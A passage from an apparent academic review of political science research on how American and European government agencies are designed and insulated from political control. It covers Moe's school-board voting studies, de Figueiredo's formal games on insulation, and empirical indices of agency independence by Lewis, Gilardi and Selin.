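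Other explanations compete with Carpenter's. Pinchot was a friend of President Theodore Roosevelt, who had asked Congress for the forest transfer in 1901, so the transfer may owe as much to the president as to the bureau. Carpenter's account of Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture chemist who campaigned for twenty years for the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, is also disputed. Coppin and High argue in *The Politics of Purity* that Wiley was quietly allied with firms that stood to gain from regulation, which would make his success look more like ordinary interest-group politics. Carpenter also credits postal officials with free mail delivery to farms. But Congress gave Postmaster General John Wanamaker little attention when he asked for a much larger program in the early 1890s, and his experiment ended soon after he left office in 1893.

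The method is also vulnerable to hindsight. A bureau's reputation is easiest to see after the bureau has won, so a historian who already knows the winners may find good reputations among them. Comparing Interior with the two successful departments helps, but three departments is a small sample.

### Employees who help choose their overseers

Moe (2006) later argued, in *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, that the principal-agent literature had overlooked elections as a source of bureaucrats' power. The literature attributes that power to what bureaucrats know and their overseers don't. But public employees can also vote and organize in the elections that choose their overseers, which lets them "control their own controllers".

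Moe's evidence came from American school boards, which are nearly all elected, employ the teachers and bargain with their unions. He collected the names and zip codes of employees in 70 unionized California districts and matched them to county voting records. To study turnout, he used nine neighboring districts in Los Angeles and Orange counties, where many teachers live in one district and work in another. He summarized the evidence for general readers in *The Union Label on the Ballot Box*, published in Education Next.

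The median turnout of registered voters in the 1997 and 1999 board elections was 9 percent. In Charter Oak in 1997, 7 percent of registered voters voted, compared with 46 percent of the teachers who lived and worked there. Across all districts and elections, including votes on school bonds, the median turnout gap between such teachers and ordinary voters was 36.5 percentage points.

Moe tested whether teachers voted more because they were more public-spirited or better educated than their neighbors by looking at teachers who lived in a district but taught elsewhere, and so had no job at stake in the local election. In Claremont in 1997, 57 percent of teachers who also worked in the district voted, against 23 percent of those who worked elsewhere and 18 percent of voters generally. The teachers who worked elsewhere voted less than those employed locally in every case that allowed a comparison,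 and their median lead over ordinary voters was only 7 points. Janitors, bus drivers and other staff who lived and worked in a district voted almost as heavily as its teachers, with a median difference of 4 points, although most were poorly paid and poorer people usually vote less. These results make job interests the most likely explanation, but, as Moe acknowledged, they can't separate the employees' own motives from the unions' work in getting them to the polls.

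Whether these votes decide elections is less certain. Between 8 and 55 percent of teachers in the nine districts lived where they worked, and the rest could not vote there. Moe worked through the Charter Oak race of 1997, in which the margin between winning and losing was 89 votes:

| | Employees | Share living in the district | Turnout | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 350 | 22% | 46% | 35 |
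| Other staff | 354 | 50% | 41% | 73 |
| Total | 704 | | | 108 |

The 108 votes exceed the margin, but about 18 of these people would have voted anyway at the district's ordinary rate of 7 percent. The roughly 90 extra votes barely cover the margin, and only if every extra voter backed the same candidate and gave no vote to that candidate's closest rival.

Moe's stronger evidence on outcomes covers 1,228 candidates in 245 California districts from 1998 to 2001. For candidates who did not already hold a seat, union support raised the chance of winning about as much as incumbency did, and possibly more. Some of that effect may come from unions picking likely winners, which Moe says they sometimes do when they endorse incumbents. In interviews with 526 candidates, Moe also found limits on union power. Business groups sometimes organize against the unions, mostly in large cities, and board members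 seem to become somewhat less pro-union after serving for a while.

Looking only at contested races also leaves out many school board elections. A report on 16 states, discussed on Education Next's *The Education Exchange*, found that half of the races had no more candidates than seats. Unions may have scared off challengers in these races, or nobody else may have wanted the job.

Later work links school board elections to what boards do. Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, compared school districts that vote on the same day as major elections with those that vote at other times, when turnout is lower. The districts that voted at other times paid beginning teachers with a bachelor's degree 1.5 percent more, and the most qualified teachers 4.2 percent more. Hartney (2023), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that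 union support for incumbents was consistently related only to whether the district had raised senior teachers' pay, and not to gains in pupils' achievement. These findings fit Moe's argument, although a pay difference of a few percent suggests influence well short of control.

School boards are a favorable setting for the argument because they have few voters and a large, organized staff. Federal employees are a tiny part of the electorate that chooses a president, and Moe's evidence doesn't show that they can influence that choice the way school employees can influence a board election.

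### National security agencies

Moe's theory depends on interest groups that care about an agency's structure, and such groups are scarcer in defense and intelligence. Carpenter left the military and the State Department out of his study because presidents have more constitutional authority in foreign policy. In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Amy Zegart studied the harder cases of the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

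Zegart argued that the usual theory of American agencies describes domestic regulators. Much of what national security agencies do is secret, so outside groups know little about it, and legislators win few votes by attending to it. Presidents care much more about these agencies. The agencies are also closely connected, so a new one threatens the budgets and duties of those that already exist. She therefore expected presidents and existing departments to dominate the design of new agencies, with Congress in a secondary role.

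The fight over unifying the armed forces after the Second World War supports her argument fairly well. President Truman and the Army wanted a single department, but the Navy feared losing its aircraft and the Marines. The National Security Act of 1947 left the services in separate departments under a Secretary of Defense with little staff. The Joint Chiefs got no chairman and at most 100 staff officers. The act also required the CIA to coordinate intelligence, while the military services, the State Department and the FBI kept their own operations. The Navy behaved much as the landlords do in Moe's theory, and it got a weak central authority because it could delay the bill.

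That suggests Moe's account of compromise applies more widely than his account of who makes the compromises. The agencies also developed differently after their founding. The 1947 act let the National Security Council assign the CIA "other functions and duties", and presidents used that clause to build up covert operations without a new statute. They also made the council's staff their own instrument. The Joint Chiefs, whose structure protected the separate services, changed much less until 1986, when Congress made the chairman the president's principal military adviser despite resistance from the Navy's leaders. By Williamson's test, the 1947 design may have been the best available at the time, but it no longer was by 1986.

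The evidence has two weaknesses. One statute set the legal form of all three agencies, so they are closer to a single case than to three. The Navy's leverage came partly from its friends on congressional committees, so it is hard to treat Congress as uninvolved.

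## Does political uncertainty lead to insulation? A formal test of 2002

The Navy pressed for a weak Defense Department to guard against rivals it already had. Moe also attributes clumsy agencies to the fear of future governments, and de Figueiredo examined that part of the theory with two mathematical games. He set them out in full in a 2001 working paper and published a version in the *American Political Science Review* in 2002. To test Moe's logic without data, he wrote down Moe's assumptions, varied each side's odds of winning office, and worked out whether insulation follows.

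### Sparing the other side's program

In the reciprocity game, two interest groups compete for office term after term. Group A wins each term with probability γ and group B with probability 1 − γ, whatever happened before. The winner runs its own program and, if it finds the other group's program in place, either overturns it or keeps it. Suppose A is the tenants, whose program is their housing inspectorate, and B is the landlords, whose program is repair grants. A program running alone is worth 1 a term to its owner and nothing to the other group. If both programs run, each group gets β, a number between 0 and 1, so the winner gives up 1 − β that term by keeping the other program.

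Neither group can insulate anything in this game, so only the landlords' fear of retaliation protects the inspectorate. De Figueiredo assumes the harshest possible retaliation. Each group spares the other's program until the other breaks the truce, then overturns that program whenever it can. Retaliation that lasts only a fixed number of terms gives the same pattern of results.

Suppose the tenants win and find the grants running. If both sides keep the truce, the tenants get β in every term. A gain one term ahead counts δ times as much as a gain now, so the total is β/(1 − δ). If the tenants cancel the grants, they get 1 now, and afterwards they get 1 in the terms they win and nothing in the others, for a total of 1 + δγ/(1 − δ). The truce is worth keeping if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

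β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − γ).

The landlords' condition is the same with the odds reversed, β ≥ 1 − δγ. A truce needs both groups, so the stricter condition decides:

β ≥ 1 − δ·min(γ, 1 − γ).

The term min(γ, 1 − γ) is the weaker group's chance of winning. The stronger group always faces the stricter condition because it has less to fear from retaliation. With δ = 0.9, the truce requires β of at least 0.55 at even odds, 0.64 at 60–40 and 0.82 at 80–20. At 80–20 the weaker group would accept a truce worth as little as 0.28, but the stronger group must also agree.

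So restraint is easiest when the two sides are evenly matched, which is when de Figueiredo says political uncertainty is greatest. Moe expected uncertainty to make opponents destructive, but in this game the two sides show restraint only because they might lose office.

β must always be above one half, so the two programs together have to be worth more than either one alone. De Figueiredo gives several reasons why they might be. Groups may dislike risk, policies may work better when they last, and each side may care more about its own program than about stopping the other's.

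It is less clear that uncertainty itself sustains the truce. In a footnote, de Figueiredo compares even odds with a system in which the two groups alternate in office. Each governs half the time in both, but with fixed turns the truce needs β of only 1/(1 + δ), or 0.53 when δ is 0.9. Fixed turns work slightly better because a group that breaks the truce knows the other will retaliate next term, while under even odds it might stay in office for several terms. Regular turnover helps sustain the truce, but unpredictability makes restraint a little harder.

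#### Policies that cannot run side by side

Landlords and tenants can have separate programs but must share one rent cap, so De Figueiredo extended the game to policies on a single scale. Each group prefers a different point, and its loss is the square of the policy's distance from that point. Suppose the tenants want 0, the landlords want 10, and δ = 0.9. Under his conditions, if the two groups are equally likely to win, both would keep indefinitely to any compromise between 3.3 and 6.7. If the tenants win 80 percent of the time, the range is 1.5 to 4.2.

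Uneven odds narrow the range and move it toward the stronger side, but they don't eliminate it until one side wins more than 99 percent of the time. This leaves much more room for compromise than the threshold of 0.82 suggests, because the two sides can adjust the compromise to their relative strength, whereas β was fixed. The result depends on both sides caring about the future and strongly disliking extreme outcomes. At δ = 0.5, a compromise is possible only if the odds are exactly even.

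Separate branches of government make restraint harder. De Figueiredo considers the case where a group must control several institutions at once to change policy. With three institutions contested independently, the threshold in his formula is about 0.65 for even odds and 0.99 for 80–20, again with δ = 0.9. A group that overturns the other side's program can expect to benefit for longer, because the other side must control all three institutions to retaliate.

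### Paying for insulation

The insulation game adds the choice Moe wrote about. The first time a group wins office, it can insulate its program. An insulated program runs forever regardless of what the other group does, but it is worth only α times as much, where α is less than 1. If α is 0.7, insulation wastes 30 percent of the program's value in every term.

Suppose δ is 0.9 again and β is 0.5, which is too low for a truce, so insulation is a group's only protection. All later terms together count nine times as much as the present one. A group in office that wins 20 percent of the time can expect 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 without insulation. With insulation, it gets α when it governs and half of α when its rival does, totaling 6.4α. It therefore does better by insulating if α is above 0.44. The stronger group, which wins 80 percent of the time, can expect 8.2 without insulation and 9.1α with it,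 so it insulates only if α is above 0.90.

Those sums assume that the rival has not insulated. If it has, its program is always there, and a group that wins office can never have the field to itself. It then loses less by making its own program clumsier, so it will accept a somewhat higher cost. De Figueiredo's Proposition 3 combines the two cases into a pattern. When insulation is cheap, both groups use it, and when it is expensive, neither does. In between, only the group that rarely wins uses it. In the example, the pattern looks like this:

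| Odds | Both insulate | Only the weaker group insulates | Neither insulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | α above 0.86 | α from 0.44 to 0.86 | α below 0.44 |
| Even | α above 0.59 | at no value of α | α below 0.71 |

Proposition 4 describes the difference between the two rows. As the odds approach even, it becomes more common for both to insulate or for neither to, and less common for only one to. So greater uncertainty, as de Figueiredo defines it, can produce more insulation or less, depending on the cost.

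At even odds, the ranges overlap. When α is between 0.59 and 0.71, each group wants to insulate if it expects the other to, and not otherwise, so the model doesn't predict a single outcome. De Figueiredo notes that his propositions do not show that each outcome is the only possible one. He also assumes no such overlap in his diagram of the results, although his formulas always produce one at exactly even odds.

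### What is left of Moe's claim

De Figueiredo agrees with Moe that the risk of losing office can make public agencies worse and cannot make them better. But he rejects uncertainty as the explanation for differences among agencies. Electoral weakness explains them better, because in his model a group's willingness to insulate always falls as its chance of winning rises.

De Figueiredo thinks Moe's choice of cases hid this. Moe illustrated uncertainty with environmentalists and the EPA, and with consumers and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Both groups had been almost completely shut out of power, so they had good reason to give up much of a policy's value to protect the rest. Moe did not ask what business, the usual winner, would do with its own turn in office. In the model, business wouldn't insulate its agencies unless it gave up almost nothing by doing so. De Figueiredo adds that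 because only weak groups' agencies are slow and rule-bound, these groups look less competent than their opponents, which may seem to justify keeping them out of power.

But the disagreement is partly about how to define uncertainty. De Figueiredo says in a footnote that his results depend critically on defining it as closeness to even odds. If it means a group's own chance of losing, the results confirm the intuitions of Moe and his colleagues. That second definition is closer to Moe's argument, and it is what p stood for in the examples of drift. *Strategic Delegation?*, an experiment with US state legislators, reports that political scientists still disagree about how to define or measure electoral uncertainty.

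The 2002 article draws a stronger conclusion than the games in the working paper support. In it, de Figueiredo says that only electorally weak groups will insulate in systems with many veto points, and that the conditions for insulation are so rare that electoral competition should not count as a primary cause of bureaucratic inefficiency. The working paper reached a similar conclusion by assuming that groups create agencies at a steady rate, so that the usual winners, who don't insulate, create most of them. That assumption is doubtful for regulators, because business seldom wants a new agency to inspect it. OSHA, the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission all date from the few years when Moe's outsiders had the chance to create agencies. If weak groups create a large share of regulatory agencies, insulation could be common among regulators and still be rare in government as a whole.

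The games also leave out compromise, which is half of Moe's theory. The winner designs its program alone, so opponents cannot bargain for provisions that would make it fail. De Figueiredo acknowledges that Moe used OSHA to illustrate compromise, not uncertainty. His conclusion that inefficiency mostly has causes other than uncertainty is therefore compatible with Moe's other explanation, that opponents demanded it.

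### Radio licenses and tariffs

De Figueiredo illustrated the games with two American cases. Radio is meant to show what a secure coalition builds. The country had no broadcast stations at the beginning of 1919 and 564 by 1922, and they interfered with one another. Courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that existing law did not let the Secretary of Commerce refuse licenses or make rules. Broadcasters, listeners and religious groups wanted the government to step in, but only the broadcasters were well organized.

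The Radio Act of 1927 gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide powers, limited mainly by a requirement to serve the public interest. Each commissioner decided on licenses for one region. Congress had considered sending license appeals to the full commission, which would have made it harder for a single hostile appointee to change policy. In 1934 the Federal Communications Commission inherited most of these arrangements, and Congress again gave the courts little power to review its decisions, although some broadcasters who had lost their licenses objected. De Figueiredo concludes that the industry didn't restrict the agency because it had no reason to fear a future government.

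This fits his model, but it would fit almost any other model too. Hardly anyone opposed the agency, so the case can't show how a strong group behaves toward a weak rival. The agency was also a commission, the form Congress usually chose when it wanted to limit presidents' influence over an agency, so it counts as uninsulated only if we look at its procedures alone.

The tariff case involves a real rivalry, since Republicans favored high tariffs and Democrats low ones. In the thirty Congresses from 1871 to 1931, Republicans controlled both houses eighteen times and Democrats five, with divided control in the other seven. Counting only undivided control, the odds were about 78–22, which puts the reciprocity threshold at roughly 0.80 with δ at 0.9. As expected, the truce failed. Tariffs rose under Republicans in 1890, 1897, 1922 and 1930, and fell under Democrats in 1894 and 1913. The exception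 is 1909, when Republicans lowered them.

However, a tariff is set on a single scale, like the rent cap. In de Figueiredo's own extension, odds of 78–22 still allow a lasting compromise, nearer to the Republican position, as long as δ is above about 0.55. So the odds alone don't explain why the parties failed to settle. They may have cared too little about the future, or may not have minded extremes much.

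In 1934 the Democrats passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which gave the president much of the power over tariffs. De Figueiredo follows Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast (1997), who argue that presidents answer to the whole country and so favor freer trade than Congress does, even when they are Republicans. The Democrats gave up direct control over rates so that tariffs would be lower once they lost Congress. The Republicans had never tried anything similar, as the model predicts for the dominant party.

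The same Democratic Congress passed both the radio law of 1934 and the tariff law. De Figueiredo treats the radio law's winners as secure because he takes the broadcasters as the relevant group, but he treats the tariff law's winners as weak because he takes the party, judged by its record since the 1870s. Yet in 1934 the Democrats had just won large majorities, and McNollgast attribute the light procedures of New Deal agencies to the Democrats' confidence. The games describe interest groups, and an analyst who can switch between groups and parties can find either kind of winner in the same year.

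### Governments that can repeal anything

Moe and Michael Caldwell asked in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government* (1994) what happens in countries without America's many veto points, and took Britain as their example. The majority party in the House of Commons can pass nearly any law. It can give an agency a detailed mandate, but the next majority can repeal that mandate just as easily.

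Moe and Caldwell conclude that British groups gain little by fighting over structure, and therefore expect British agencies to have fewer rules and work better. According to Altintas and Marin (2004), in *Design and Timing in Bureaucratic Reform in Presidential vs Parliamentary System*, Moe and Caldwell expected British governments to protect their policies informally, through reputation and by co-opting opponents.

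The reciprocity game describes the same situation, since no group in it can bind its successors. De Figueiredo adds that policy can still be stable in such a country if the parties are evenly matched. So an agency with no legal protection may survive after its creators lose power, because their opponents expect to need the same favor.

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied a similar question using records of 723 British agencies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. A change of party made no difference to an agency's risk of abolition, although they had expected governments to abolish more of the agencies set up by ideologically distant predecessors. Right-wing governments and heavily indebted ones abolished more agencies. Agencies meant to assure outsiders that regulation would stay predictable were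 less likely to be abolished.

These findings count against the fear that each new majority will wipe out what the last one built, but they can't show that the parties were sparing each other's agencies. Greasley and Hanretty argue that abolishing a regulator damages the government's reputation with investors, which would restrain a party even if it never expected to lose office. The governing party also changed only once in those years, in 1997. And a hostile majority can change an agency's policy without closing it, a distinction Greasley and Hanretty emphasize.

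Moe and Caldwell's account also doesn't easily explain why parliamentary countries create so many independent regulators. Gilardi (2007) notes that such agencies have spread rapidly since the late 1980s and are now common in every European country. If a new majority can easily undo them, they should offer little protection against it. Governments may create them to reassure investors. Or the agencies may be hard to undo because most European governments are coalitions, in which several parties have to agree before anything changes.

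Altintas and Marin take up the second possibility and argue that outside the United States and Britain the prediction often reverses. Many Latin American presidents govern by decree with weak legislatures, so a successor can easily discard what they built. In South Eastern Europe, coalition governments find it hard to create an independent agency but equally hard to abolish one. Altintas and Marin also expect strong presidents to wait until the end of their terms to insulate an agency, because doing so reduces their flexibility, and parties in a shaky coalition to do it at once. They don't test these hypotheses.

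On this view, what matters is how many actors must agree to a change, whether or not the country has a president. But that number may mislead. Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2008) argue in *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* that actors who deal with one another repeatedly may be able to change policy when circumstances require it and leave it alone otherwise, however many of them hold a veto. A related paper by Scartascini argues that adding veto players does not necessarily make change less likely. If they are right, the survival of an insulated American agency depends partly on how its opponents usually deal with other political actors, as well as on the votes they would need to repeal it.

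## When legislators insulate agencies, and how insulation is measured

Nobody records an interest group's odds of winning the next election, so researchers testing these ideas on real agencies looked up which party held the White House and Congress when an agency began, and the form its founding documents gave it. These data barely test de Figueiredo's claim that weak groups insulate most, because a group can be weak while its party is strong. But they do show how often legislators insulate agencies, and what they do when the president is an opponent.

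### Agencies that presidents create alone

Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, collected 425 agencies that began between 1946 and 1995 and appeared in the federal government's official manual. Congress created 180 of them by statute. Presidents and their appointees created the other 245, by executive order, by a department head's order, or by a reorganization plan like the one that produced the EPA. The percentages show how often each kind of agency had features that limit a president's control:

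| Feature | Statute (180) | Executive order (43) | Department order (172) | Reorganization plan (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for appointees | 31 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A board or commission in charge | 45 | 42 | 5 | 20 |
| Limits on who may be appointed | 41 | 26 | 2 | 13 |
| A required balance between parties | 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

(The article's text gives somewhat different figures for boards and fixed terms at the statutory agencies, but the contrast with the agencies that presidents create is the same.)

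Fixed terms and party balance requirements come almost entirely from Congress, as Moe's account of presidents predicts. But presidents used boards nearly as often in executive orders as Congress did in statutes, so a board alone is weak evidence that someone wanted to insulate the agency from the president. The overall figure for presidents is low, at 13 percent, mainly because of department orders, most of which set up ordinary bureaus inside a department.

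Agencies that presidents create also tend to be smaller than those that Congress creates, with first budgets averaging $2.0 billion against $4.1 billion in 1992 dollars. Some of the difference in design may therefore reflect the kind of work the agencies do rather than who created them.

Howell and Lewis use the Peace Corps to show how a president can get an agency that Congress would not have created. Two Democrats in Congress had proposed sending volunteers abroad, and Republicans dismissed the plan as a "juvenile experiment". President Kennedy then created the Peace Corps by executive order. By the time Congress gave it a statute, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Congress could still have refused to fund the agency, which would eventually have closed it. But a spending bill usually needs only a simple majority, and few members want to hold up a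 huge budget over one small agency.

If presidents act when Congress can't, they should create more agencies when Congress is divided. Howell and Lewis measured division by how widely members' voting records were spread within each chamber and how far apart the two chambers were. When their index rose from one standard deviation below its average to one above, a new agency was 10 percent more likely to come from executive action. With an alternative index, based on the distance between the two chambers' majority parties, the figure was 18 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in division added 0.4 to 0.8 executive-made agencies a year, or two or three per administration, which is a modest effect given that the government added about eight agencies a year.

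Howell and Lewis also found that presidents created fewer agencies by executive action under divided government, when the president's party does not control both houses. This happened even though a president facing a hostile Congress has more reason to act alone, perhaps because such a Congress is less willing to fund the new agencies. In a model that counted both kinds of agency together, divided government was associated with about a third fewer agencies created by executive action and about 50 percent more created by statute. When they modeled the executive-created agencies separately, the effect was too uncertain to rely on. Since statutory agencies have more insulating features, divided government could produce a more insulated bureaucracy even if Congress never changed how it designs agencies.

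### Does divided government lead to insulation?

A Congress that distrusts the president can insulate agencies, but it can also delegate less by writing more detailed statutes. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared delegation to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it. Congress can write the details of a policy itself, which takes time and expertise, or leave them to an agency, which may drift from what Congress wants. Epstein and O'Halloran scored important postwar laws for how much discretion each gave the executive. Under divided government, Congress gave the executive less discretion and delegated a larger share of authority to bodies outside the president's direct control.

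B. Dan Wood and John Bohte's "Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design" (2004) treats an agency's features as transaction costs that the enacting coalition imposes on anyone who later wants to change the agency's policy. They expected a coalition to raise these costs when it conflicted with the president and when it doubted it would stay in control. Their analysis of founding statutes broadly supported this.

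The best-known test is David Lewis's book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), which covers agencies created from 1946 to 1997. *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design* (Lewis 2018) restates its theory. In that theory, members of Congress want more insulation the further their preferences are from the president's, and they consider future presidents as well as the current one. But the harder it is for Congress to agree, the more likely the president is to get the design he prefers. Lewis measured disagreement between Congress and the president by divided government, expectations about the president's future by his approval rating, and Congress's ability to agree by the size of the House majority. He measured insulation by the agency's location and by four features, including fixed terms and a multi-member board,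 each tested separately.

The theory therefore predicts that a hostile Congress insulates agencies only when its majority is big enough to get its way. In the statistical model, the effect of divided government is b + dM, where M is the share of House seats that the majority holds, and b and d are estimated from the data. For illustration, suppose b is −6 and d is 10. Divided government then makes insulation less likely when the majority holds 55 percent of the seats (an effect of −0.5) and more likely when it holds 65 percent (+0.5). The effect changes sign at 60 percent. Interpreting b alone would be misleading, because b is the effect of divided government when the majority party has no seats.

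In Lewis's estimates, the switch comes at a majority of 57 to 63 percent, depending on the feature. Only about 20 percent of the cases have majorities above that point. He also reports how uncertain the estimates are, which the book had not done. For four of the five measures of insulation, the results are consistent with divided government having no effect.

#### The dispute over Lewis's evidence

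Corrigan and Revesz (2017), in *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, argued that legal scholars had misread Lewis. Law journals cited his book for the claim that divided government produces independent agencies, when his own estimates showed the reverse "under almost all plausible scenarios". Lewis replied that large enough majorities do occur and that his claim was always conditional. He concedes more than he seems to, because if majorities are large enough in only a fifth of cases, then in most cases the estimated effect of divided government is to make insulation less likely, and anyone who cites the book for the unconditional claim is wrong.

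Corrigan and Revesz then built their own dataset of 68 agencies and found that the Senate mattered but the House did not. When the Senate majority opposed the president, a bigger majority made insulation more likely, and Congress was less likely to insulate when the president was popular. They suggested that the Senate's importance may come from the filibuster or from its power to confirm appointees. Lewis reads their results as showing that raising a hostile Senate majority from 50 to 60 percent adds 25 to 36 percentage points to the chance that a new agency has a given insulating feature, from a baseline of about 33 percent.

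When Lewis re-estimated his models using the Senate instead of the House, the switch came at 60 or 61 percent, which he notes is about the share needed to end a filibuster. That fits the idea that Congress needs to be able to act, but the match is partly luck, because Lewis's data start in 1946 and ending a filibuster took two thirds of the senators voting until 1975.

The finding about popularity is harder to interpret. A popular president is more likely to stay in office, so an opposing Congress has more reason to insulate agencies from him. But he is also better able to resist insulation. The result suggests that resistance matters more, which supports Lewis's third proposition but is little evidence of whether legislators plan for future presidents.

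Lewis also criticized the new data. Because Corrigan and Revesz worked backward from the agencies that existed in 2015, and left out bureaus inside departments, they dated the Social Security Administration to 1995 and the Department of Labor to 1977. A wrong date may also mean a wrong record of who controlled Congress when the agency was created. In addition, 53 of their 68 agencies were insulated in some way, although about 90 percent of federal employees work in executive departments. Lewis argues that leaving out so many ordinary agencies hides the effect of divided government.

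That depends on which ordinary agencies are missing. Suppose Congress creates 10 insulated agencies and 40 ordinary ones under unified government, and 20 insulated and 30 ordinary under divided government. The insulated share is 20 percent in unified periods and 40 percent in divided ones. If a dataset misses half the ordinary agencies in both periods, the shares become 33 and 57 percent, and the gap does not shrink. But if it misses 30 ordinary agencies from the unified periods and none from the divided ones, the shares become 50 and 40 percent, and divided government seems to reduce insulation. Lewis doesn't make this distinction, but his examples support his argument. Many of the abolished agencies he lists date from the world wars, the New Deal and the Great Society, when one party nearly always held the presidency and both houses.

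The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since both find that a strong opposing majority insulates agencies and that a weak one often can't. They disagree about how much this explains. In The Regulatory Review's *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies* (2017), Corrigan and Revesz wrote that party alignment accounts for little of the variation among agencies, and that researchers should use case studies to explain the rest. Their example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose unusual budget independence they link to Elizabeth Warren's advocacy. Lewis replied that a factor that can double the chance of an outcome is important even if much variation remains unexplained, and that studying fewer cases is an odd way to explain more.

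Neither dataset tests Moe's claim very directly. Divided government measures whether Congress and the president disagree today. The groups in Moe's theory insulate agencies because of what may happen later, and they may do so even when a friendly president is in office.

### European regulators

Gilardi's work on Western Europe comes closer to a test of political uncertainty. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, define independent regulators as those outside the direct control of elected politicians. Gilardi had earlier built an index of regulators' legal independence, covering seventeen countries and seven sectors. He scored features such as how long an agency's head serves, who can dismiss the head, and whether the agency controls its own finances. He then compared the scores with the likelihood that a government with different preferences would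 replace the one in power.

Governments that were more likely to be replaced gave their regulators more independence, as Moe would expect. But regulators of utilities and markets were also more independent than those dealing with areas such as food or the environment, which fits the idea that governments grant independence to reassure investors. Regulators were also more independent where fewer actors could veto a policy change.

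That last result fits poorly with Moe's view that insulation is worth little where one majority can repeal it. Gilardi argues that many veto players already make policy hard to change, so governments that have them need formal independence less. Both could be right if formal independence protects American agencies because repeal is difficult, and British agencies because, as Greasley and Hanretty argued, abolishing them would look bad.

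### What counts as insulated

All these results depend on what researchers count as insulation. The traditional legal test goes back to 1933, when President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a Federal Trade Commissioner. The Supreme Court held in 1935 that the president could not remove such officials for political reasons. Scholars afterwards tended to call an agency independent if, like the FTC, it had several members with fixed terms and protection from removal.

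Removal protection is an imperfect test of an agency's independence. Selin (2013) points out in *What Makes an Agency Independent?* that the statutes of the Federal Communications Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission contain no removal protection, although both are generally considered independent. Six bodies inside executive departments do have it, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Lewis admitted that his book also made a mistake here by treating fixed terms as equivalent to removal protection.

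The test also leaves out other ways politicians can steer an agency. Datla and Revesz's *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* surveys agencies for several of these features, including partisan balance and authority over budgets and communications with Congress. A president who can't fire a commissioner can still have the budget office hold up the commission's rules, if the law allows it.

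#### Selin's index

Selin recorded 50 features in the current statutes of 321 agencies. Of these agencies, 107 have leaders whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and the other 214 are bureaus within them. Earlier studies had relied on the law that founded each agency, but Congress keeps amending those laws, and has amended the Department of Energy's more than 40 times since 1977. Measuring how independent an agency is now therefore requires current statutes, though founding laws are the right evidence for what a coalition wanted at the start.

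She then assumed that an agency's independence is a hidden quantity that nobody can observe directly, but that leaves traces in the statute. Teachers make the same kind of assumption when they infer a pupil's ability in algebra from the answers to many questions, some of which are more revealing than others. In Selin's model the expected value of feature j for agency i is

β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the agency's hidden score. β₁ⱼ says how closely the feature follows that score, and random error accounts for the rest. A computer simulation estimates all these numbers at once, along with how uncertain each one is. If long terms, staggered terms and quorum rules usually turn up together, the model takes what they have in common as the hidden trait. It gives little weight to a feature that turns up anywhere.

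Selin decided beforehand that there would be two scores. Seventeen features, such as terms, removal protection, expertise requirements and the agency's location, go into a score for decision makers. Ten others go into a score for policy decisions, among them whether the agency escapes review by the president's budget office, can go to court without the Justice Department, and has its own source of money. (The rest of the 50 features are not in the model.) Both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so a score of 2 is very high. These come from the 2013 working paper:

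| Agency | Decision makers | Policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.865 | 3.819 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | −0.716 | 4.025 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 1.729 | 3.355 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.788 | 2.084 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission | 1.973 | 1.031 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | −0.363 | 0.316 |
| NASA | 1.815 | −0.115 |
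| OSHA | −0.457 | −0.143 |
| White House drug policy office | 0.282 | −0.733 |

The Federal Reserve Board, which sets monetary policy, is high on both. Its seven members serve staggered fourteen-year terms, the law protects them from removal, and the board needs five members present to act. Congress does not fund the board, and nobody else in the executive branch has to approve its decisions.

The Federal Aviation Administration, a bureau in the Department of Transportation, has an administrator with a five-year term but no removal protection. Its policy score is high because the budget office reviews neither its budget nor its communications with Congress, and because the agency uses administrative law judges, whom agencies can rarely fire. The old test would put it in the same category as every other bureau.

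NASA is close to the opposite. Its statute requires civilians in certain posts and provides for specialized scientific staff, which raises its score for decision makers. On policy, it has to go through the budget office and the usual congressional funding process, and the Secretary of Defense can review what it does. Selin describes its policy score of −0.115 as among the lowest, but most bureaus in her table score lower. The standard deviation around NASA's estimate is also large, at 0.444, so its true score could easily be above average.

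OSHA and the commission that hears appeals against it are far apart, as one would expect from the bargain of 1970.

#### Odd results

The policy scores mostly look sensible, but the decision-maker scores do not. In the same table, the heads of the Central Intelligence Agency (1.903) and the Agency for International Development (2.154) score as more independent than the governors of the Federal Reserve, although a president could dismiss either of them at will. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau scores below the EPA, although in 2013 the bureau's director had removal protection and the EPA's administrator had none. Agencies seem to score higher if they stand outside the departments, hire under their own personnel rules and set qualifications for their leaders, and lower if they sit inside a larger body. Those are real features of an agency's structure, but they are far from what most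 people mean by a protected decision maker.

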